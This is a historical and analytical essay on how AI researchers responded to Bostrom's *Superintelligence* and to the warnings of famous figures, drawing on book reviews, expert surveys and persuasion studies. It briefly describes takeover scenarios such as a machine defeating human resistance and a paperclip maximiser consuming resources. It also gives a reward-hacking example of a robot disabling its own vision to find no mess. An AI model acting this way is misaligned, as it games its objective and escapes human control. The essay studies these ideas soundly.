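Three technically trained readers reviewed *Superintelligence* at length, and each objected to a different part of it. Ernest Davis, whose review appeared in the journal Artificial Intelligence in 2015, had doubts about treating intelligence as a single quantity. He also challenged Bostrom's reason for expecting machines to pass quickly from ordinary human ability to genius. Bostrom had pointed out that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a man. Davis agreed, but replied that a small gap may still take a long time to cross. He reasoned that people like Einstein are so rare that researchers know less about what made him exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

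Davis also accused Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence", enough to defeat eight billion people resisting extermination. MIRI answered that Bostrom never claimed omnipotence. But Bostrom's fifth step requires a machine that can win against human opposition, so a weaker form of the objection is still relevant.

Davis thought it would be fairly easy to make a machine follow human morality, but Bostrom's suggestion that it might search for a better one alarmed him. He worried that such a machine might conclude, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that people are vermin. Davis said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. He also wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons. He agreed with Bostrom that a general AI was "potentially dangerous" but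 disagreed about how hard the danger would be to contain.

Miles Brundage, a science policy researcher at Arizona State University, was the most favorable of the three. He accepted both of Bostrom's theses about machine goals and left open whether an intelligence explosion would happen. He thought the book had demolished what Bostrom calls the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. His complaints were mostly about the last chapters, where Bostrom advises society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones but says little about which technologies to choose or how to do it. Brundage thought more democratic control of AI might be important whether or not superintelligence arrived.

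The journal received Brundage's review of the book on September 4, 2014, and the revised version on July 11, 2015. Musk's remark about the demon and Gates's Reddit answer came between those dates, so Brundage must have added his complaint about newspaper rebuttals of the two men while revising. Both men admired the book, and the revised review explained what they had and had not meant.

Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, was the harshest. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), he wrote that he had felt obliged to read Bostrom's book because the public now treated machine learning as AI and so took the book to be about his field, though he had never seen himself as an AI researcher. He complained that people "quoted as gospel" what Bostrom wrote, even though Bostrom was neither a social scientist nor a machine learning researcher. Naam had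 made the same complaint about the expertise of Musk, Hawking and Gates.

Lawrence argued that the difficulty of prediction limits intelligence. Small errors in a model of the world grow the further ahead it is used to predict, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation, so beyond some point extra intelligence hardly helps. He therefore expected machine intelligence to level off, although he tended to agree with Bostrom that it would do so far above the human level. He also doubted that a machine could outdo people in every respect. By his rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹³ calculations for every bit it can communicate, compared with about ten for a computer. He thought people had become intelligent partly by learning to guess one another's thoughts, and that a machine without such a tight limit on communication might never develop the same abilities.

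Lawrence's most interesting objection was to the paperclip machine that reaches its target and keeps using resources to check that it has. He thought a machine that behaved so stupidly would not be a superintelligence. In his view, an intelligent agent holds back when the outcome is uncertain, because acting uses energy.

Lawrence and Bostrom defined intelligence differently. Lawrence defined it as using information to save energy in pursuit of a task, so for him waste is unintelligent. Bostrom defined it as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. If a machine's goal includes no penalty for using resources, then raising its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent justifies using any amount of them. Calling that machine unintelligent would not make it safer. Lawrence's machine stops because its goal includes such a penalty, which somebody has to put there.

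Lawrence had a better argument against preparing early. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly predicted that people would travel to the Moon, but he had them go there in a shell fired from an enormous gun, so regulations based on his prediction would have been little use to NASA. Lawrence also feared that images of Armageddon were distracting people from an existing problem that Bostrom had left out, the power of fairly simple programs fed with huge amounts of personal data. The Future of Humanity Institute invited him to give a seminar about his criticisms.

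| Writer | Accepted | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and Horvitz | Machines can do harm by following bad instructions; loss of control deserves study | An intelligence explosion |
| Davis | General AI is potentially dangerous | A fast takeoff; the power that intelligence brings; the difficulty of giving machines human morality |
| Brundage | Orthogonality; instrumental convergence; the need to start early | Nothing outright, but he left the explosion open |
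| Lawrence | Machines may level off far above people | That a superintelligence would pursue a simple goal; the value of preparing far ahead |

None of these writers dismissed the whole argument, and their objections varied too much to form a single rebuttal. Those who read the book closely argued about premises that had never appeared in the headlines.

Bostrom spoke to a larger audience of researchers in early 2016, at AAAI's conference in Phoenix. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University with a grant from Musk's program, called him the conference's most controversial speaker in recent memory. Conitzer saw colleagues complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others urged open-mindedness without endorsing him, and Conitzer assumed that most people shrugged and went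 back to work. Etzioni got a laugh by calling the talk blissfully free of data, but he quickly acknowledged that the subject made this unavoidable. Dietterich asked what experiments could test whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

Conitzer traced the wariness to the AI winters, which had taught researchers to avoid anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. They had also watched programs beat people at chess with special methods that did not carry over to other problems, and had concluded that the hard problems were elsewhere. But he pointed out that most of the field had also dismissed deep learning until a few stubborn researchers made it work. His account is one person's impression of a conference, though he was unusually well placed to give it.

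### Safety research without superintelligence

In June 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed the kind of experiments that Dietterich had found missing, though for a different question. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), they proposed to study accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They noted that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. "One need not invoke these extreme scenarios," they wrote, and doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They cited the critics Davis and Lawrence on this point.

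They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
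| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The first two arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third, the designer knows what the robot should do but can't practically check often enough. The last two can occur even with the right objective, because the robot has to learn from limited experience.

The work is hard because a designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase but can't list everything else it shouldn't damage. The designer could instead penalize any difference between the current state of the world and its state at the start, but the robot would then resist every change, including changes that people make. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can be unsafe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.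 A third idea is to penalize the robot's influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence counts the distinct outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses scores just one bit. Such a penalty might even lead the robot to break the vase on purpose, to remove the option of breaking it later.

Amodei and colleagues kept the part of Bostrom's argument that people could test on a small scale. A robot may break a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases, just as Bostrom's paperclip machine does harm because its objective leaves out everything except paperclips. Amodei and colleagues took no position on an intelligence explosion or human extinction, and wrote that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge". They thought small accidents could cause "a justified loss of trust" in automated systems, a backlash like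 the one feared from hype, but with engineers responsible instead of alarmists.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had ties to people who worried about superintelligence. Paul Christiano, one of its six authors, had a grant from the program Musk funded. The paper credited MIRI with studying some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level" and thanked Viktoriya Krakovna and Daniel Dewey for their comments. It also thanked Norvig, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever. Researchers who disagreed about Bostrom's conclusion could therefore work on the same list of problems, just as they could sign the same letter in January 2015.

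In September 2016 the first panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, the project Horvitz had started, published its report. The panel, whose members included Brooks and Etzioni, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and did not expect machines with lasting goals of their own in the near future. Bostrom could have accepted that finding, since he had not said the threat was imminent. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), an article for people who teach AI, summarizes the same attitude more completely. After quoting Musk and Gates, it calls the singularity "a low-probability problem" compared with others, but adds that "the stakes are extremely high".

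### Müller and Bostrom's survey, before the warnings

Articles and panels show what a few dozen people thought, but finding out how common their opinions were required surveying a larger group. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran such a survey in 2012 and 2013, before the 2014 and 2015 warnings from Musk, Hawking and Gates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results, which Bostrom had already used in his book.

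Müller and Bostrom polled four groups. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the response rate was 43 percent at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 65 percent at a conference on artificial general intelligence, 10 percent in a Greek AI association, and 29 percent among the hundred most cited AI authors. In all, 170 people replied, or 31 percent. They were asked when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040, the date Bostrom cites in his book.

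Müller and Bostrom's sample is a poor guide to machine learning researchers. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, counted 72 people from the conference on general intelligence, whose participants had chosen to work toward it, and 29 from the group of most cited researchers. The invitation may also have affected who replied. Müller and Bostrom told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, and urged them to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. Some skeptics may still have preferred not to help with the book.

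The groups differed most over the danger. Respondents assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, to five possible long-term effects of such machines. The whole sample gave "existential catastrophe" an average of 18 percent, while the most cited authors gave it 8 percent, according to figures that Scott Alexander collected on Slate Star Codex. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had used the lower figure in his World Economic Forum article of December 2014, although the higher one would have supported his case better.

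*1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), published by the computer security company Sophos with a picture of a zombie apocalypse, treated an average estimate as a count of people. An average of 18 percent could mean that every expert saw an 18 percent chance of disaster, or that 18 percent were certain of it and the rest saw no danger. The second reading makes a field of mostly uncertain people look as if it has a large faction of doomsayers.

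### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Etzioni suspected that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, answered. Walsh reports that they included Hinton, Brooks and Norvig.

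| Answer | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, although he had not asked them whether it was. He counted everyone who thought it was more than 25 years away as unworried, reasoning that anything that distant was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

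One of them was Russell. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, complained that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's answer. They pointed out that Bostrom himself put more weight on late dates than most experts did, and so fell into the same category. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

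Dafoe and Russell were right that predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from judging how dangerous it would be, but their own figures also need care. They wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers in the earlier survey, a group of 29, had seen at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That could mean as few as fifteen people. The word "inevitable" is also stronger than what Etzioni's fellows had said, since they had only picked a period.

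In a response that November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, but still said that claims about the risk needed data. He also told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. The newsletter BioEdge nonetheless used the poll to contrast "experts in artificial intelligence" with a book that "celebrities like Tesla boss Elon Musk and Bill Gates" had endorsed.

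The poll does show that leading AI researchers overwhelmingly thought superintelligence was either distant or impossible. It is weak evidence of what machine learning researchers in particular thought, because AAAI's fellows come from every branch of AI and must usually have worked in the field for at least ten years.

### What machine learning authors answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence about machine learning researchers' views. Katja Grace, whose doubts about the intelligence explosion Brundage had cited, and four colleagues contacted all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) responded. They answered in May and June 2016, after AlphaGo's victory and more than a year after Gates's warning. The invitation did not mention the subject and respondents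 were paid, so strong opinions about superintelligence were less likely than usual to influence who responded.

The sample still has weaknesses. Respondents had on average about 40 percent fewer citations than a random group of nonrespondents, and about two and a half years less experience. The survey's funders included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, and three of the five authors, Grace, Dafoe and Owain Evans, were at Bostrom's institute. Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions.

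Respondents were mostly hopeful about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (the survey's example was human extinction) at 5 percent.

| Long-run effect | Müller and Bostrom, all respondents (average) | Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors (average) | Grace and colleagues (median) |
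|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% | 25% |
| Neutral | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 8% | 5% |

The last column doesn't add up to 100 because each figure is a separate median. A median of 5 percent means that at least half of those who answered put the chance of something like human extinction at 5 percent or more. That is a high risk for such a severe outcome, but the same respondents thought a good outcome much more likely than a bad one, so reporters could have written either an alarming or a reassuring headline from the same answers.

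Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's reply in the Edge discussion of November 2014, arguing that a machine will often push whatever its objective omits to extreme values. They asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem. Eleven percent said it was not a real problem and 19 percent said it was not an important one. Another 31 percent called it moderately important, 34 percent important, and 5 percent among the most important in the field. In total, 70 percent thought the argument, which Musk, Hawking and Gates had left out of their warnings, pointed at a problem that was at least moderately important.

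The answers to the next question were much less encouraging for Russell. Asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63 percent said less or much less valuable, and only about 8 percent said more. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them must have thought the problem was important but could wait. Ng and LeCun had been telling reporters something similar, though Ng had been more dismissive of the problem itself. The survey suggests that their view on timing was fairly typical of the field, and that it was unusual for researchers to call the whole subject science fiction.

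Respondents were more favorable toward safety research in general. Forty-seven percent wanted society to give it more priority than it had, and 11 percent wanted less. This can be reconciled with the previous answer, because a person can want society to give more priority to a small field and still think that most of their colleagues have more valuable problems to work on.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the answers, which is a reason not to rely on any single number. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 45 years. When they asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the forecast reached 50 percent in 122 years. Alexander noticed on Slate Star Codex that the answers about an intelligence explosion also seemed inconsistent.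 The median respondent saw only a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of matching them, but 29 percent thought the argument for an explosion was probably "broadly correct", and another 21 percent gave it about even odds. Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, wondered whether researchers found the argument sound without expecting the event, or did not know what the phrase meant.

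Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. Most of the researchers English-language reporters quoted in 2015 worked in North America, so press coverage may have given the impression that the field expected this later than it did.

Toby Walsh, who had signed the January 2015 letter while calling the danger distant, ran the fourth survey in January and February 2017. He asked 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing program when machines would be able to do most human jobs. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2061 among the conference authors, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. Walsh concluded that public expectations might need to be dampened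 to avoid another AI winter. His result supports the complaint that the public thought AI was further along than researchers did. But the readers had chosen an article about a machine beating people, so they may not represent the public, and Walsh did not ask anyone about danger.

Surveys from before and after 2014 and 2015 cannot establish whether the warnings changed researchers' opinions. In 2012 and 2013, the most cited authors gave catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent, while the median in the 2016 survey was 5 percent. A few very worried people can raise an average without moving the median, and the two surveys also sampled different groups and defined the machines differently. Even if the figures were comparable, deep learning had advanced so far by 2016 that nobody could separate its effect from Musk's.

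None of the four surveys included a question about Musk, Hawking or Gates. Grace and colleagues showed all their respondents the argument under Russell's name, so they measured how machine learning researchers judged it when it came from a colleague. To test whether the name affected that judgment, they would have had to show half of the respondents the same words under Musk's name.

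## Whether the famous names hurt or helped the argument

No known study has tested whether the fame of Musk, Hawking and Gates hurt or helped Bostrom's argument. The evidence consists of participants' memories, researchers' reactions at particular moments, and experiments that tested something similar. The three men's fame could have affected how researchers received the argument in several ways, each of which would have left different evidence.

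| Possible effect | What should have followed if it was strong |
|---|---|
| Fame replaced the argument with a cruder one | Researchers rejected claims Bostrom had not made and stayed unfamiliar with the ones he had |
| Fame made expertise the issue | Researchers rejected from Musk what they accepted from a colleague |
| Fame put researchers on the defensive | Hostility appeared, or grew sharply, after May 2014 |
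| Fame brought money, attention and permission to speak | People worked on the subject who would otherwise have avoided it |
| Progress in AI mattered far more | Opinions moved when the machines improved, whoever was talking |

Several of these could be true together. A messenger effect occurs when people's response to an argument depends on who states it. Accepting an argument from Russell but rejecting it from Musk would be an example. Rejecting talk of demons because it is a weak argument would not be, since it would have been just as weak coming from Russell.

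### Which argument researchers heard

In January 2015 MIRI complained that when Musk cited Bostrom's book, commenters rushed to echo or dismiss Musk and rarely looked at the book. It said the debate had become "more of a referendum on people's positive or negative associations" with the word "AI", and that someone who tested image software for a living would naturally take Bostrom and Hawking for naive technophobes. MIRI thought most researchers were hearing the arguments secondhand, and that some had seen only melodramatic headlines and tweets. MIRI agreed with Bostrom, so it had an interest in blaming how others retold his arguments, but it also called most of the coverage surprisingly thoughtful.

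Etzioni, who disagreed with Bostrom, made a similar complaint in 2016. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that Hawking, Musk and Gates always added a qualifier such as "eventually" or "could", and that he agreed with their qualified claims. Over a thousand years, he said, AI could possibly spell doom for humanity. He thought the qualifier got "lost in translation". He was therefore objecting in good part to the version that reached the public, although he also thought the long-term discussion distracted people from jobs and weapons.

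If the warnings spread the alarm without the reasoning, many researchers should still be unfamiliar with it. Severin Field measured this about ten years later in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Among the participants, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. But 51 percent agreed that advanced systems would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, so some were familiar with the idea but not the term.

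Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. No one measured familiarity in 2013, before the warnings, so it is possible that even fewer researchers would have come across the idea without the famous names.

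Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who considers catastrophe almost certain, also blames the way the argument was retold. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he wrote that some skeptics had seen only weak versions of it, and that sensational coverage had probably given many researchers a "Terminator-aversion". He found it hard to believe that an intelligent person could study the best literature and remain unconvinced. But Davis and Lawrence both read Bostrom's book closely and still rejected important parts of it. Yampolskiy classified objections and their likely causes but did not measure how common any of them were.

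He also summarized remedies proposed by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which include educating prominent voices and avoiding close association with polarizing ideas. In 2015, educating prominent voices would have meant persuading Musk to explain why a machine would do harm, and avoiding polarizing ideas might have meant keeping some distance from him. GCRI's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) introduces Baum's own paper, which is about the different danger that people could express doubt about superintelligence for political ends. Most of the researchers who answered Musk gave reasons that anyone could examine, so politics alone can't explain their skepticism.

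### Defensiveness before and after the warnings

Two months before Hawking's article, Russell described his colleagues' attitudes in an interview summarized in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). According to the notes, some AI experts already saw talk of risk as a technophobic attack on the field. For years the subject had been left to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. A workshop Russell ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", gave him the impression that most people in the field did not want to discuss the long-term effects of success in AI.

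Musk, Hawking and Gates therefore did not create the defensiveness. They may have made it worse, but nobody measured it before and after they spoke. Russell also gave reasons for the neglect that were unrelated to anyone's reputation. He said researchers had more immediate problems to work on and no technical framework for studying this one. He proposed a retreat of a week or two at which about a dozen researchers would begin to build that framework.

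Researchers also feared losing funding when no celebrity was involved. Yampolskiy reports that a technical paper on deliberately malicious AI led senior researchers to contact its authors out of concern for the field's funding.

David Krueger's account suggests that the three men's lack of expertise was not the problem, because an expert fared no better. Krueger began a master's degree in Bengio's group in Montreal in 2013 because he was worried about human extinction. In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that people around him dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that came before machine learning. Russell had co-written the standard textbook, but researchers working on neural networks considered his expertise the wrong kind.

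A more recent case suggests that warnings from insiders also meet distrust, though for different reasons. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that his employer had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people treated the post as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Critics questioned his company's motives rather than his knowledge of the technology. However, the reaction came from the general public as much as from researchers.

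### July 2017: Musk warns the governors

Researchers' irritation with Musk himself was clearest in July 2017, when he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He asked for regulation before disaster struck, and said people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". Researchers had had almost three years to learn Bostrom's argument by then, and Musk was again presenting the danger as killer robots.

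Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of AAAI, said that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate. Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* also collected replies from Twitter. François Chollet, a deep learning researcher at Google, thought AI made a few existing threats worse but might not create new ones. In response to the idea that Musk knew better because he had access to the most advanced systems, Chollet's colleague David Ha wrote that he had access too, and "frankly I'm not impressed at all by it". Pedro Domingos, whose introduction to machine learning Gates had recommended a year earlier, posted only a sigh.

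Kambhampati and Ha objected partly to who was giving the warnings. Kambhampati cited a 2016 White House report on AI that did not support Musk's worries about superintelligence. That was an appeal to authority, as was the claim that Musk's companies gave him special knowledge.

In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, others objected to the priority Musk gave the danger. Etzioni wrote that Musk's "obsession" distracted from the issues of jobs and weapons, and that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Martin Ford, a writer on automation, considered Musk's concerns legitimate but expected the danger to be at least 30 to 50 years away. Toby Walsh called the remarks alarmist because most of the researchers he had surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least 50 more years. He agreed with Musk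 that governments should start regulating AI, but he meant the "stupid AI" already in use.

Walsh's second reason for calm was that a "healthy research community" was, he wrote, working on the dangers of superintelligence, and he expected it to find the right safeguards in time. Musk's ten million dollars had helped pay for that community, so a skeptic could reject Musk's warning by pointing to research Musk had helped fund.

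Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, came closest to addressing the part of Bostrom's argument that Musk had again left out. She wrote that there were "no independent machine values", only human ones. She was right that people set a machine's objective, but Russell's King Midas problem arises when they set the wrong one.

About a year earlier, 70 percent of the machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had judged Russell's version of the argument to be at least moderately important. Musk's name may explain why the replies to him were less favorable, but the contrast fits equally well with researchers preferring the better argument, since Musk and Russell had used different words. The survey had also asked whether the problem was important, not whether governments should act at once, and reporters had chosen whom to quote in 2017.

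### Money, attention and permission to speak

In The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015), Bostrom said that people like Musk and Hawking were valuable mainly because they "draw attention to the issues and can funnel resources". The research itself, he said, needed people with backgrounds in mathematics and theoretical computer science, working closely with machine learning practitioners. He also thought it was too early to involve governments in treaties, whereas Musk had been asking for regulatory oversight since October 2014.

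Bostrom's *Superintelligence* received considerable attention. Oxford University's case study for the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's assessment of university research, reports more than 250,000 copies sold and translations into 31 languages, and it cites the endorsements by Musk and Gates. Universities submit such studies to show their impact, so Oxford had reason to count generously. The sales also don't show who was convinced. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described Bostrom as having the status of a sage among Silicon Valley's elite, while many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible or distracting.

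Court records from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Sam Altman thought Musk's public support could help recruit researchers. Altman, who then ran the start-up program Y Combinator, was planning a new AI laboratory with Musk. Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarizes a June 2015 email in which Altman asked whether Musk would visit about once a month, or at least support the laboratory publicly to help with recruiting. In the same email, Altman was happy to leave Musk's name off a planned letter about regulation, and Musk answered, "Agree on all."

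Altman evidently expected Musk's name to attract researchers. In November Musk wrote that he would have to "bite the bullet" and admit to being properly involved, and in December that the whole point of the press release was to attract top talent. In his draft, he told candidates that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. Ilya Sutskever, the former Hinton student who had attended the San Juan meeting, joined anyway. In September 2017 Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman told Musk they really wanted to work with him, although they feared he would end up with sole control of a human-level AI.

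So at least some excellent machine learning researchers were not put off by Musk's talk of demons. But the emails are weaker evidence that he persuaded them of anything, because people could join OpenAI for the chance to build advanced AI. That was its main business, and it did far more to advance the technology than Bostrom's argument required.

The same emails are evidence against the suspicion that Musk was insincere. He wrote privately that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". He had a jury to persuade in April 2026, when he testified that AI "could kill us all" and again mentioned *Terminator* (Fortune, 2026), but he had none in mind when he wrote the emails. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had been content with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself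 as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman. It also reported an OpenAI employee's testimony that Musk called him a "jackass" when challenged over AI safety. The verdict does not resolve any question about superintelligence, and SecurityWeek reported that the judge had warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The trial may have made Musk a less credible messenger in 2026, but it can't explain how researchers received him eleven years earlier.

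Fame may also have made the subject harder for researchers to avoid. In the first part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls telling his labmates, before Bostrom's book came out, that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth". They looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that anyone held views on the question. After the book appeared, the press discussed simplified versions of its argument, which Krueger remembers annoying virtually all AI researchers. He believes they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

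Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger and sent the interview to his research group, along with an article criticizing the January 2015 open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He argued that some distortion in the press was a minor drawback worth accepting, and that it was "clearly not just a matter of" Musk's ten million dollars distorting the institute's priorities. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Around that time, Bengio argued in person that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

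Krueger says the press simplified the argument and researchers felt attacked, but their responses started a discussion in which a student could raise a better version of it. According to Krueger, Bengio moved fairly quickly from something like "this is nonsense" to accepting that a few people should work on the problem. Krueger's account is the best evidence that the publicity helped inside a leading deep learning laboratory.

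However, Krueger wrote his account years later, as a campaigner. He was already worried in 2012, so the celebrities did not recruit him to the cause. It is also hard to divide the credit for the discussion among the three famous men, Bostrom's book and the open letter. Etzioni gave a second piece of testimony in 2016, when he told Scientific American that he thought Google, Facebook and other companies had formed the Partnership on AI in response to fears that machines would take over. He considered those fears overblown but thought the partnership was a very good idea.

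Publicity has not clearly moved the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. They think people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and see no connection between stories of extinction and their own lives. If this is right, the warnings got more attention than commitment even from the general public, the audience celebrities reach best.

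### Experiments with texts and speakers

Three small studies have tested how people respond to arguments about AI risk, two of them with AI researchers. Vael Gates, who studies AI researchers' opinions, and Collin Burns showed introductory materials to 28 randomly selected machine learning authors. Vael Gates reported that they preferred technical pieces written by machine learning researchers for their colleagues. Several said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Their favorite was a series by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, his November 2014 reply on Edge, came fifth of eight.

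That preference would have worked against Bostrom, a philosopher, even if Musk had never read his book. But Gates and Burns varied the author, style and content together, so they cannot say which mattered. They also measured what researchers liked, and a commenter pointed out that an article could do well by saying very little about the danger.

Severin Field's survey randomly assigned each participant one of four texts to read: Russell's essay, an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired news article that did not discuss existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

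The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as

n ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is the spread of the answers and δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to be fairly sure of detecting. On Field's five-point scale, σ was about 1.2. Only 87 people got as far as the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about one whole point. Comparing each person's answers before and after helps, but not enough to detect a small shift.

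Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares, of MIRI, co-wrote. Eighty-nine people answered both before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

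This pattern is consistent with the idea that public warnings persuade newcomers but leave specialists unmoved or slightly annoyed. It could also arise if specialists had already made up their minds. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and a fifth of the experts in a group of 89 may be only a handful of people. Soares was also measuring the effect of an event about his own book.

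To isolate the effect of celebrity, researchers would need to show Musk's remark about the demon and Russell's argument about objectives to participants, with each text under Musk's name for some and Russell's for others. They could then measure how much the name matters when the text is the same, and how much the cruder argument hurts when the name is the same. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points between the two names would take 256 people under each name, or 512 altogether. At Field's response rate of about 10 percent, that means inviting more than 5,000 researchers.

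Even this experiment could not measure the effect the famous names had in 2015, because researchers now know about Musk's lawsuit and his own AI company, and they have used language models that nobody had then.

### The forecasts after a decade

If progress in AI mattered most, the skeptics' forecasts should be a large part of the story, because their most common reason for not worrying was that superintelligence was far off. Most of the dates they forecast are still in the future.

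| Forecast | Made | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI fellows: nobody chose superintelligence within ten years | March 2016 | Correct; the ten years ended in March 2026 |
| Legg: human-level AI in the mid-2020s | Cited in May 2015 | Too early, if it means matching people at everything |
| Brooks: with spectacular luck, "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years | November 2014 | Runs to 2044, with no agreed test |
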